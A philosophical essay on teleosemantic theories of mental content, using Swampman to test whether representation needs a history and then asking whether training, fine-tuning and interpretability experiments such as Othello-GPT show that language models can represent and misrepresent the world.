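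Brian Porter's example is more difficult because it involves people. Most people have three types of colour-sensitive cone in each eye, but some are born with four and can tell apart colours that look the same to everyone else. Porter argues that their additional colour representations don't result from selection. Yet these people seem able to make mistakes with them. If unusual lighting made two identical pieces of cloth appear to differ in one of the extra colours, we would naturally say that the person had misperceived the cloth.

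These states could have a history in two ways. Millikan could say that they have derived functions, like a new bee dance, because selection favoured a visual system that represents whatever colour differences the cones pick up. This seems plausible if the extra cone uses the same mechanisms as the others. Alternatively, the states could have acquired functions as connections in the developing brain competed. Porter thinks some of the evidence suggests that the brain builds its colour system without such competition, but he grants that much about the process is unknown. So the example may yet depend on how the brain develops.

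### What happens when Swampman starts to learn

Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content when he appears, so he too denies premise 4. But premise 2 describes only Swampman's first moment. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea thinks Swampman's states can acquire content as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results. Davidson similarly held, in a footnote, that a creature formed by accident could come to think, but would need time to acquire the right causal history. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, also argues that Swampman's states come to have content, but he requires some cause that keeps the relevant structures in place and gives them a function.

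This makes the result easier to accept. On the first night, the shepherd's duplicate makes no mistake about the dog. After it has spent some weeks finding sheep by sight and being rewarded for it, its visual state means "sheep", and it is wrong if it takes a dog for a sheep. The change might come even sooner on Shea's theory, since an output can also acquire a function by helping an individual stay alive. Swampman's first steps out of deep water might give some of his states a little content.

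But Swampman's behaviour needn't change when he starts to represent things. He could take a dog for a sheep on the first night and again a month later, with the same pattern of firing in his brain, and only the second would be a misperception. Shea can say that the second mistake has an explanation the first lacks, because the state now leads to failure when the condition behind its earlier successes is missing. This won't satisfy someone who thinks Swampman saw the bank from the start.

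### Functions without selection

Some philosophers connect content to function but do not define function by a history of selection. They can accept the argument's conclusion because it applies only to historical theories.

On Bence Nanay's *modal* theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a trait has the function of doing X if doing X would contribute to the organism's fitness. An inner state represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to fitness. Nanay applies this only to the states that guide action most directly. If it would help Swampman for one of these states to carry information about where the bank is, that state represents where the bank is, even in his first second of life. The state can also be wrong, because it may fail to carry the information that would help him.

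The difficulty is that it would be useful to the shepherd if the state R carried information about sheep, but also if it carried information about bulls, thin ice or tomorrow's weather. Nanay therefore needs to count only the possibilities that are close enough to the actual situation. If these are the ones in which R does roughly what it does now, it may be hard to exclude "sheep or dog at night" as R's content. Marc Artiga and Justin Garson have both criticised his theory of function.

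Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others, especially relatives. On his theory, a sensory state represents something if two conditions hold:

- whatever produces the state has the function of making it carry information about that thing;
- the state can guide the organism's behaviour with respect to that thing.

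Contributions are regular or irregular only relative to a population, and Piccinini allows this population to extend into the past. If Swampman belongs to the human population, his eyes have the function of helping him to see. But he isn't related to any human being, so he would have to belong to it because he resembles humans. If he forms a population of his own, it is unclear what his eyes regularly do in the first second of his existence.

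Garson argues more generally that all the main theories of function depend on history, including those whose defenders call them ahistorical. Some of these define a part's function by what is typical for parts of its type. But if a disease blinded most people tomorrow, eyes would still be for seeing, so what is typical has to include what eyes did before. Others define a function as what would help an animal in its natural habitat, and its natural habitat depends on where its ancestors lived. Cummins's causal-role theory doesn't refer to history, but Garson thinks it needs history to explain malfunction.

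If Garson is right, we can't give Swampman misperceptions just by choosing a different theory of function. But his argument doesn't show that the necessary history is one of selection, and it doesn't count against theories of content that do without functions. One such theory is *success semantics*, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927. As Papineau describes it, a belief is true in circumstances where the actions it prompts would satisfy the person's desires, and a desire is for whatever typically results from it and makes it go away. Swampman's thirst leads him to drink water and then stops, so it is a desire for water. The theory relies heavily on the word "typically", since a punch in the stomach can also end hunger.

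### How can the past explain what someone does now?

Even without Swampman, historical theories have trouble explaining how content could affect behaviour. The shepherd walks towards the animal because of what is happening in the shepherd's brain at that moment. If the content of R depends on events from years ago, it doesn't seem able to affect what the shepherd does now. Dretske illustrated the general worry with a soprano whose singing shatters a glass, which would have broken whatever her words meant.

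In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske answered by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* makes something happen now, while a *structuring cause* explains why that trigger has that effect. When a room gets cold, for example, the drop in temperature triggers the heating. The electrician's earlier work connecting the thermostat to the heating is a structuring cause, because it explains why a drop in temperature turns the heating on.

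In the shepherd's case, the steps are:

1. In the past, R occurred when there were sheep.
2. Walking towards the animal when R occurred therefore led to sheep, which rewarded the shepherd.
3. The reward strengthened the connection between R and walking.
4. Tonight a dog causes R, and R triggers walking.

For Dretske, R's content explains behaviour because what R indicated during learning helps to explain why R now leads to walking rather than running away.

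One objection is that this explains how the connection was formed, not what it does tonight. Swampman's brain has the same connection without the same past, and it moves his legs just as well. Miguel Ángel Sebastián uses an imaginary creature like Swampman to argue that teleosemantics can't explain why representational properties matter to behaviour. Dretske could reply that the two walks look the same but have different explanations, since the shepherd's connection exists because R occurred when there were sheep, while Swampman's exists by chance. But that explanation relies on earlier Rs. Tonight there is only a dog, and the content of tonight's R still does nothing to explain the shepherd's walk.

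Dretske's answer also applies more easily to learning than to evolution. Elliott Sober compared natural selection to a teacher who admits only children who can already read. Her admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. If the comparison is right, selection explains why there are toads that snap at worm-like things, but not why a particular toad's brain has the connection that makes it snap. Dretske agreed, so he thought only learning gives a state the kind of content that explains an individual's behaviour. Neander disagreed with Sober, arguing that selection over many generations affects which new variations can arise and so helps explain the traits of individuals.

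Papineau thinks content was never needed to explain bodily movements. If someone believes there are lobsters in a bay and puts traps there, states of the brain can explain how the traps got into the water. The truth of the belief helps explain why there are lobsters in the traps later. This is a better account of what content is for, but it doesn't require a history, since the same belief in Swampman would help explain the same catch.

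Papineau thinks history is useful for practical reasons. A person who knows that a spinning wheel was originally a bicycle can better understand why it spins cotton so awkwardly. Similarly, it is hard to work out how a brain operates without asking what its parts evolved to do. He also compares representations to watches. We could call anything portable that keeps good time a watch, whether or not anyone designed it, but he sees no point in doing so when every actual watch has a designer. These considerations support studying the history of representational systems, but they don't show that Swampman lacks perceptions, and in the passage about watches Papineau doesn't claim that they do.

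### Would Swampman be conscious?

Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If they are right and Davidson was conscious when the lightning struck, Swampman is conscious when he appears. Historical theories would then have to allow that a being that represents nothing can have sensations, such as that of red. Critics of Papineau's view of sensory experience find this hard to accept.

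Dretske thought that conscious experience is a kind of representation and that representation requires a history, so Swampman has no experiences. He therefore denied that consciousness depends only on a person's present physical state. Neander and Papineau separate consciousness from representation, so on their views Swampman could have the same sensations as Davidson, though the sensations would not be about anything. Papineau says that conscious states do represent things in ordinary people, but not because they are conscious, and that the same feelings could have represented something else.

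Peters argues that Dretske's answer makes consciousness useless. If conscious experience requires a history of selection, the first animal with a new kind of pain state felt nothing, while its offspring, which behaved the same way, felt pain. Feeling pain would then make no difference to what an animal does. But it surely does, for example when someone pulls a hand away from a hot plate.

The objection is too quick as stated, since different causes can have the same effect. One lamp may run on a battery and another on mains electricity, but each power source still makes its lamp light up. The objection is still serious for Dretske, because the important difference between the animal and its offspring is in their pasts, and the same brain process seems to move the limb in both.

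Michael Tye, who also thinks that experience is a kind of representation, at first held that Swampman would be conscious. In 1998 he proposed that the states of a creature with no design represent what they track while the creature is functioning well in the place where it has settled. Peters describes an animal that wastes energy avoiding harmless slithering creatures. The creatures then catch a disease that would kill the animal, so avoiding them becomes useful. On Tye's proposal, the animal's inner state would now acquire content and could become conscious, although nothing in the animal had changed. Tye later came to agree with Dretske.

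Neander and Papineau avoid these results, but their view has an awkward moral consequence. Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, then a graduate student at King's College London, asked Papineau whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that they might be conscious even if they had no beliefs or desires. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people who eat meat think cows are conscious too. They object to killing humans because humans make plans and form relationships, which Swamppeople can't do on a historical theory.

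This objection led Papineau to say in 2001 that merely possible Swamppeople might have beliefs and desires after all. He now denies that they would, so he has to answer the objection again. He could keep another part of his earlier answer, that what matters morally is the role beliefs and desires play, not the history of the states that play it. Killing Swampman would then be wrong because he has states that do everything plans and attachments do, even though those states aren't about anything on Papineau's present theory.

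## Whether training gives an artificial network the right kind of history

Unlike Swampman, an artificial neural network has a history, because its developers trained it. If historical theories of content are right, whether a network can represent anything, and so misrepresent it, depends on whether training can do what natural selection and learning do for animals.

Most of this debate is about *large language models*, networks that take in text and produce text. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a symbol-processing computer to someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises a similar difficulty for language models, which process lists of numbers called vectors. When a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", its vectors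 might be about the city, or only about which words tend to follow others.

### Selection, learning or design?

A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its *weight*. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that the training text reads "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and that after the first five words the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2. The model's *loss* is higher the less probable it rated the actual word, and here it is 2.32 bits. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates the *gradient*, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then multiplies the gradient by a small number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 with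 a gradient of 3 becomes 0.47. These changes make "Warsaw" slightly more probable in that context, and the algorithm repeats the process over a very large amount of text.

Training isn't natural selection in the usual sense. There is normally one network, not a population of rivals that reproduce at different rates, and the changes to its weights aren't random. Neander defines function in terms of inclusive fitness and genotypes, so on her definition the network's parts have no functions.

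Learning is a better comparison. On Shea's theory, learning from feedback can give a system functions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this idea to training. An animal usually has to act before it gets a reward, whereas the training algorithm makes "Warsaw" more probable even if the model has never produced that word. Early training therefore looks more like copying than like reinforcement. But once some connections help to predict "Warsaw", they survive further training because weakening them would raise the loss, much as learning preserves a useful habit.

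Training also involves design, since engineers choose the text, the loss and the general structure of the network. But they don't usually choose its inner states, and may not know which ones will develop. A breeder who keeps only the trees with the sweetest apples is in a similar position. The breeder's wishes help to explain why later trees make more of a certain enzyme, but so does what the enzyme did in earlier trees, and the breeder may never have heard of the enzyme. In the same way, an inner state of a network can owe its function to what it did during training, even though engineers decided what the training would reward.

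Mentioning the engineers' wishes here isn't circular. Those wishes can't explain how content first arose, but once people have thoughts, those thoughts can be among the causes that give something else a function.

### Probable answers and true answers

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the statistics of the islanders' messages and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It may send a sensible reply about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think it cannot connect the word with coconuts. They argue that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

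Williams asks whether structural correspondence could make that connection. In some language models, for example, the inner states for similar colours are similar. But this match could be a side effect of how people who can see colours write about them, since their writing reflects how similar the colours are. The model may be using only a match between its states and the statistics of colour words. Like Shea, Williams holds that a correspondence fixes content only if the system's use of it helps to explain its success at a task. To apply this test, we need to know what the task is.

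Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. Whether that answer is a success depends on which task we give the model.

| Task | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the most probable next word | Success | Failure |
| Name the capital | Failure | Success |

Williams uses the model's training to choose between these tasks. In *pre-training*, the stage described above, the loss depends only on which token comes next in the text. If the usual continuation of a sentence is false, pre-training still favours it. A model with no other training therefore has the task of producing probable text.

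Many models then go through *fine-tuning*. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, often after being told to favour helpful and honest answers. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the language model's weights. Williams argues that this process selects against false or unsuitable answers *because* they are false or unsuitable, so a fine-tuned model can have the task of answering truthfully.

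The task of the whole model doesn't determine what its inner states represent. A model whose task is to produce probable text might still represent countries' real capitals as a step towards doing so. For example, to continue a story about someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the right capital and then choose a different one. Or it might use only associations between words. To find out which, Williams suggests that researchers could adjust the inner states to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change helps the model more. The statistics can differ from the facts because, for example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". A change helps a model with only pre-training if it makes its output more probable, and helps a fine-tuned model if it makes its answers truer.

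The two kinds of training differ less than this suggests, because truth affects both through people. Most authors write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is, and raters prefer "Warsaw" for the same reason. The main difference is that raters judge the model's own answers, so they can reward a true answer that few people would have written, whereas pre-training penalises any answer that differs from the text, even a true one.

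### Truth or approval?

The final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), reaches a conclusion similar to Williams's without relying on structural correspondence. It gives two conditions, drawn from teleosemantics, under which an inner state refers to something in the world:

- the state stands in suitable causal and informational relations to that thing;
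- a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

In a summary of the paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that text can meet the first condition because the people who write it live in the world and write about it. The connection is indirect, as is most people's connection with quarks and ancient cities. For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning. If fine-tuning rewards accurate answers, states that help produce them persist because they carry information about the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) also argue that language models satisfy key conditions of the main theories of representation, including teleosemantic ones.

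Schüle (2024) argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning mainly controls a model's output and doesn't significantly change its inner states, since earlier models showed similar abilities without it. This may be compatible with the second condition. Selection can preserve a trait for a new reason without changing its form, so a state that developed in pre-training could survive fine-tuning because it now helps to produce true answers. But it could also survive only because nothing in fine-tuning acts on it. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether fine-tuning would have restored the state if someone had weakened it.

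A more serious problem is that raters make mistakes. Suppose they judge 100 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false answer. They prefer the true answer in 90 pairs and a popular misconception in the other 10. The rewards then match the truth in 90 pairs and the raters' approval in all 100. Papineau could exclude "eagle or cloud" as the meaning of the vervets' call because looking up at a cloud brought no benefit. The same reasoning doesn't exclude "true or widely believed" here, because the popular misconceptions earned the same rewards as the truths.

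The reward model adds another causal step between truth and the network's weights. Truth affects the raters, their preferences shape the reward model, and its scores change the weights. Saying that the scores matter only as a means of getting true answers, as Neander says of light and surfaces, would make content depend on the engineers' intentions after all, since the scores serve that purpose only because the engineers want true answers. The problem would be smaller if a program checked each answer, as it can in arithmetic, because false answers would then receive no reward.

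Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", since the pressures that shaped them were so unlike those that shaped human concepts. A mild example might be a content somewhere between "true" and "what careful raters accept". A model that repeats a popular misconception might then be correct by its own standard, even though the sentence is false.

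They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough in a few domains. A network that has learned only to predict legal moves in a board game can have states that track the position on the board, and experiments show that these states affect its predictions. But the list of moves determines the position, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a fact about the list. The example therefore doesn't show that the state is about anything beyond the data. By contrast, no list of sentences guarantees which city is Poland's capital.

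Wu (2026) raises a more general difficulty in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system that already uses its states in the right way, but Wu thinks it can't explain how a system first comes to use them as representations. Networks seem to provide an answer, since we can describe how later layers come to depend on earlier ones using only weights and losses. Wu would reply that this explains only *statistical encoding*, in which states summarise patterns in data, and that going further requires the network's later processing to be sensitive to what a state is about.

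Wu therefore recommends looking at cases in which content and word statistics diverge, and cites studies in which models do worse when familiar associations no longer help. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. But Wu's proposal is similar to Williams's experiment, and both imply that further evidence about how networks work could change the answer.

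### Words that inherit their reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from the words a model produces rather than its inner states. Suppose some ants happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The pattern isn't about Peano or anyone else. Now suppose Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads the same sentence in a short article and sends it in a text message. He has no other information about Peano. His message is false, since Gödel proved this, but it is about Peano because Luke's use of the name goes back through other people's uses of it to Peano himself.

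A model trained on the same article might produce the same sentence. Its use of "Peano" also goes back to Peano, through the people whose use of the name for him put it in the training text. If this is the right kind of connection, the model's sentence is false in the same way as Luke's, even if the model has no knowledge of Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the answer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They don't claim to settle this, but they think models, which take part in fairly ordinary conversations, look more like Luke than like the ants.

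They support this with the case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If he learned to use it competently, most people would presumably accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. But unlike a language model, Izzy has a human brain with its own evolutionary history, so the case doesn't show that the history of the words is enough by itself.

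Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history doesn't determine its reference. The word "water" goes back to encounters with H₂O, but every encounter with H₂O is also an encounter with oxygen, and "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Something besides history has to explain why it refers to H₂O instead. This is a good objection to using history to explain how words first get their reference, but it is weaker against the claim that a model can inherit a reference that people have already established, by whatever means.

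His other objection also applies to inheritance. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach, thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If models have no such intentions, they can't pass the name on. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes the related argument that, because one expression can have several meanings, speakers' intentions are needed to choose between them.

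Mandelkern and Linzen reply that young children can use names without thinking explicitly about reference, so the intention can't be very demanding. They leave open whether models have even a simple version of it. A model's inner state or the surrounding words can show whether an ambiguous word like "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird. A critic could answer that such clues help readers guess the meaning but don't create it.

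Even if the words refer, this doesn't show that the model represents anything. The sentences in a printed encyclopedia refer to things and can be false, but the book has no inner state that is wrong about them. We would still need an account of the model's inner states to connect a false sentence with misrepresentation in the model.

### Is the content only borrowed?

Some sceptics accept that models make good use of meaningful text but deny that this gives them content of their own. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models avoid the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it, because people have already connected words with the world through perception, action and shared practices, and the models use the results.

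They define a model's errors in terms of human knowledge. For a person in situation *h*, let P_human(*h*) be the set of claims that a suitably well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(*h*) the set of claims that people would read into the model's answer. The answer is free of hallucination if and only if:

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

Under this definition, an answer is sound only if every claim in it is also in the human set. This measures whether the texts support an answer, not whether it is true. In one example, a customer-service chatbot for the company Klarna correctly answers a programming question, but this counts as a failure because the texts it was supposed to use don't support the answer. A false claim also counts as sound if the reliable texts contain it. The definition may be useful for checking chatbots, but it doesn't establish whether an inner state misrepresents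 the world.

Floridi and colleagues reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if some inner states track things in the world, this tracking is parasitic on the work of the people who wrote the text. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) also holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the right kind of grounding to ask about.

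Content could be borrowed from people either because they helped to cause it or because it depends on how they interpret it now. A child who learns "sheep" from a teacher borrows content only in the first way, and we would not say that the child's thoughts are really the teacher's. If everyone started using "Warsaw" for Kraków tomorrow, the word in a model's output would mean something else to its readers. But on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the inner state behind the word would keep its function until new training changed it. So the state's content would have come from people without depending on how they interpret it now.

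Floridi and colleagues would say that the comparison with a child fails because the child can also see and touch sheep. But they don't think cameras and robot arms would solve the problem, since a robot still processes digital representations of what its sensors detect. This standard is hard to apply to people, whose brains receive only nerve signals. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have richer, experiential access to the world. If experience makes the difference, it no longer matters much who wrote the training text.

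In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant (2025) concludes that talking to a chatbot means engaging in a fiction in which our own imagination plays a central role. This may be right about the character people seem to be talking to. But users' imagination doesn't explain why certain inner states survived training, so someone who thinks training gives those states content could accept much of what Ruyant says.

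In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a simple controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature. Engineers tune both until they work, and people judge the success of both. One could answer that the controller also represents something, though very little. Otherwise we need a further condition to exclude it, such as the constancy mechanisms that Burge and Schulte require, and it isn't obvious what would count as constancy in a model whose only input is text.

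Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model's contents depend on which states training has favoured, and why. On their view, adding cameras or a robotic body isn't enough to give a model new contents, and content doesn't require either. They are more interested in recent systems whose training combines images, bodily states and actions. If a robot's inner state persists because it helped the robot grasp cups, the cup's position directly affects whether the grasp works. A person may have chosen the goal, but no one has to judge where the cup is.

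### A copy, a coincidence and a conversation

Three cases help separate these theories. In the first, someone copies a trained network's weights to another computer. In the second, a program fills a network with random weights that happen to match those of a trained one. In the third, a trained model forms a new inner state during one conversation, without any change to its weights.

| What content depends on | Copied network | Weights matched by chance | State formed in one conversation |
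|---|---|---|---|
| Training history | Same content as the original | None at first | Has content if training favoured the mechanism that forms such states |
| Inherited reference (for output words) | Words refer if the original's do | Words don't refer at first | A new word refers if the user's word does |
| Present structure and use | Same content as the original | Same content as the trained network | Has content if the state matches something and guides the output |
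| Human interpretation | Borrowed, like the original's | Readers can still give the output a meaning | Borrowed from the user and other people |

The copy is the easiest case for historical theories. It has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of training. Hearts get their functions from earlier hearts in a similar way. If a fault in copying changes some weights and the copy answers "Minsk", a state in the copy may be failing to do what its counterpart did in the original, as a diseased heart fails to pump. Copying can also make the process more like natural selection. If developers make many copies of models that answer well and delete the others, the models form a population whose members reproduce at different rates.

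The chance match is an artificial version of Swampman. Even for a network of only 1,000 weights, each with 65,536 possible values, the number of possible combinations has more than 4,800 digits. A network that did match would give the same answers as the trained one. But on a historical theory, the internal state that produces its answer "Warsaw" would be neither true nor false, and on Mandelkern and Linzen's view, its first use of "Peano" would be like the ants' pattern. A theory based only on present structure and use would treat the two networks alike.

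Swampman starts to learn as soon as he interacts with things, but a language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it. The chance network could therefore answer questions for years without acquiring content through learning. It might still acquire some if its owners kept it running because its answers were true, since Shea also allows functions to come from what helps a system to persist. And if engineers had generated many random networks, tested them all and kept this one for its correct answers, its history would include selection. The network could inherit reference even sooner. If a user's question mentions Peano, the network may get the name from the user, much as Luke got it from the article.

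In the third case, a user tells a model that a "dax" is a sheep with one black ear, and that there is a dax in the north field. The model can then answer questions about the dax. Developers call this ability to pick up new tasks or information from a prompt *in-context learning*, and in 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière gave it as one of their reasons for optimism. No training has favoured this state, since no model has had it before. But if training favoured a mechanism that keeps track of newly introduced words, the state can get a derived function from that mechanism, as a new bee dance does on Millikan's account. On the inherited-reference view, "dax" can refer at once, since Luke needed only one sentence to refer to Peano.

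It is less clear what the new state is *about*. Suppose the user is mistaken and the dax is in the south field. The model's state matches what the user said but not where the dax is. If the raters in fine-tuning saw only conversations, they could reward the model for tracking the user's statements, but they couldn't check the fields. The state's function would then be to carry information about what the user said, and the state would be accurate. If training had instead included tasks in which the model was told where things were and then had to find them, success would have depended on their actual locations. The same kind of state could then represent the dax's position, and the user's mistake would make it false.

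Many current systems combine a model with external memory and other tools, which makes it harder to say what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the model, to one component or to the whole system over time. If the system writes "dax: north field" in a file and reads it the next day, the note may guide a search after the model's temporary state is gone. The note might get its function from training in which such notes helped the system find things, even though training never changed the file itself.

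## Experiments on representation and error inside artificial networks

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in an artificial network, change some of it and run the network again on the same input, which nobody can do with a toad's brain. If a theory holds that a certain state carries a content and guides behaviour, researchers can look for that state in a network and see what happens when they alter it.

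### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a language model represents some property of a text:

- information: the pattern carries information about the property;
- use: the model uses this information to perform its task;
- misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

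Many philosophers, including Shea, accept these conditions. Harding aims to turn them into experiments and doesn't offer them as a complete theory.

Researchers can test the first criterion with a *probe*, a small, separate program that learns to predict a property from a network's activity. For example, they might record a model's activity as it processes thousands of sentences, then train a probe to predict whether each sentence has a singular or a plural subject. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activity carries information about grammatical number. This is correlational information in Shea's sense, not indication in Dretske's. A powerful probe can be misleading because it may work out the property from information that the model itself never uses. One safeguard is to check that the same kind of probe does much worse on an untrained network.

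To test the second criterion, researchers intervene on the activity so that probes become less certain about the property, while changing other information as little as they can. They then check whether the model's performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If making the information about grammatical number less certain changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" and "were" in the old proportions, the intervention has affected something else, presumably tense.

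The test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake by the network. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because one of its states classifies "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers would change that state so that probes decode it as "noun". If the state caused the mistake, the model should then rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

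This third test is the hardest. Researchers can't directly observe how the later layers of a network interpret a state, so they have to use probes as stand-ins for those layers. Correcting one property can also disturb others that the same units carry. One shortcut is to copy in the state from a similar sentence that the model handles well, which assumes that the copied state is accurate. If two properties are so closely correlated that nobody can change one without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

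A more basic difficulty is that researchers must already have a candidate content to say which way a state needs correcting. A state that a dog causes at night looks like an error if they train a probe to detect sheep, but accurate if they train it to detect "sheep or dog at night". If correcting the state improves performance, that is independent evidence that the content is "sheep", but only relative to a task, which Harding lets the researcher choose.

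*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, as well as the reliance on a task, which makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the third criterion redundant for its purposes. Both papers may be right that researchers can identify a representation before they have observed an error in it. But researchers would still need to say what would make the state false, since otherwise they have shown only that the network uses a correlation.

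### A network that learned Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early experiment of this kind, which used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a disc's colour depends on all the moves since a player placed it.

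Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random but legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, with no rules, colours or picture of a board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

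They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A *linear* probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the units' activities, misclassified at least 20 per cent of the squares. A slightly more complex probe misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent when they applied it to an untrained network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network classifies discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no fixed set of probe weights can pick out black. Linear probes worked when the researchers used "mine" and "yours" as the categories. A probe can thus fail because researchers are looking for the wrong content, even when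 the network has a usable state.

To test whether the network used the information the probe read, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. This changes which moves would be legal. They compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. For comparison, they scored its original predictions against the altered board in the same way.

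| Altered board | Cases | Average errors, original predictions | Average errors, after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal play could produce it | 1,000 | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Legal play could not produce it | 1,000 | 2.59 | 0.06 |

After the intervention, the network predicts moves that fit the altered board but may be illegal in the actual game. This is good evidence that later layers use the state the probe found. No sequence of legal moves leads to the boards in the second row, so the later layers can't be matching whole games to familiar ones. They seem to combine information about separate squares.

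*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the findings as evidence that the network maintains an internal representation of an external board. But the state could be about the list of moves. The intervention doesn't distinguish these readings, because the altered state is false on both, and both predict the same change in the output. It is also unclear what the external board would be, since a computer generated the training games at random and nobody played them.

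The result seems to hold for more than one small model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and compared their internal states. It presents the comparison as more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

Researchers have also caused a model to make a false statement about the real world, as they had predicted. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, examined how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity patterns connected with "Dallas" led to others connected with "Texas", which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" patterns with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

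This shows that the model reaches its answer through an intermediate state, and doesn't just associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin". But the intermediate state could be about Texas or about how people use the word "Texas". The swap would have the same effect either way, because Sacramento is the capital of California and texts also associate the two names. To tell which, researchers would need a case where the facts and the word statistics differ, as in the experiment Williams suggests.

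### False outputs and false inner states

In these experiments, researchers created the false state themselves and then observed a false output. When a network produces a false output on its own, the output doesn't show the cause. An inner state may be false, or a later layer may misuse an accurate one. The network may also have made no mistake, as when a language model continues a story about someone who names the wrong capital.

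A false inner state can also be harmless, but this is difficult to detect, as Othello-GPT's figures illustrate. A probe that gets 1.7 per cent of the board's 64 squares wrong makes about one mistake per board, yet only one in 10,000 of the network's top moves is illegal. The network's state may often be wrong about a square that doesn't matter to its chosen move, or the state may be right and the probe may misread it.

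A second version of the network, which Li and colleagues trained on championship games, chose illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time, and their best probe got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong. False states about the board may have caused the illegal moves, but this version had far fewer games to learn from, which could explain both figures. Harding's third test would help show whether false states were a cause. Researchers could take an illegal move, find a relevant square that the probe reads wrongly, correct the network's state for that square and see whether it now chooses a legal move. If it did so in many cases, they would have evidence of false states that arose without anyone's interference.

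Even a failed correction would be hard to interpret. Harding points out that a network may have back-up mechanisms that cancel the effect of an intervention in an early layer. The output could then stay wrong even after the researchers corrected the state that first caused the mistake.

### Do different networks represent the same things?

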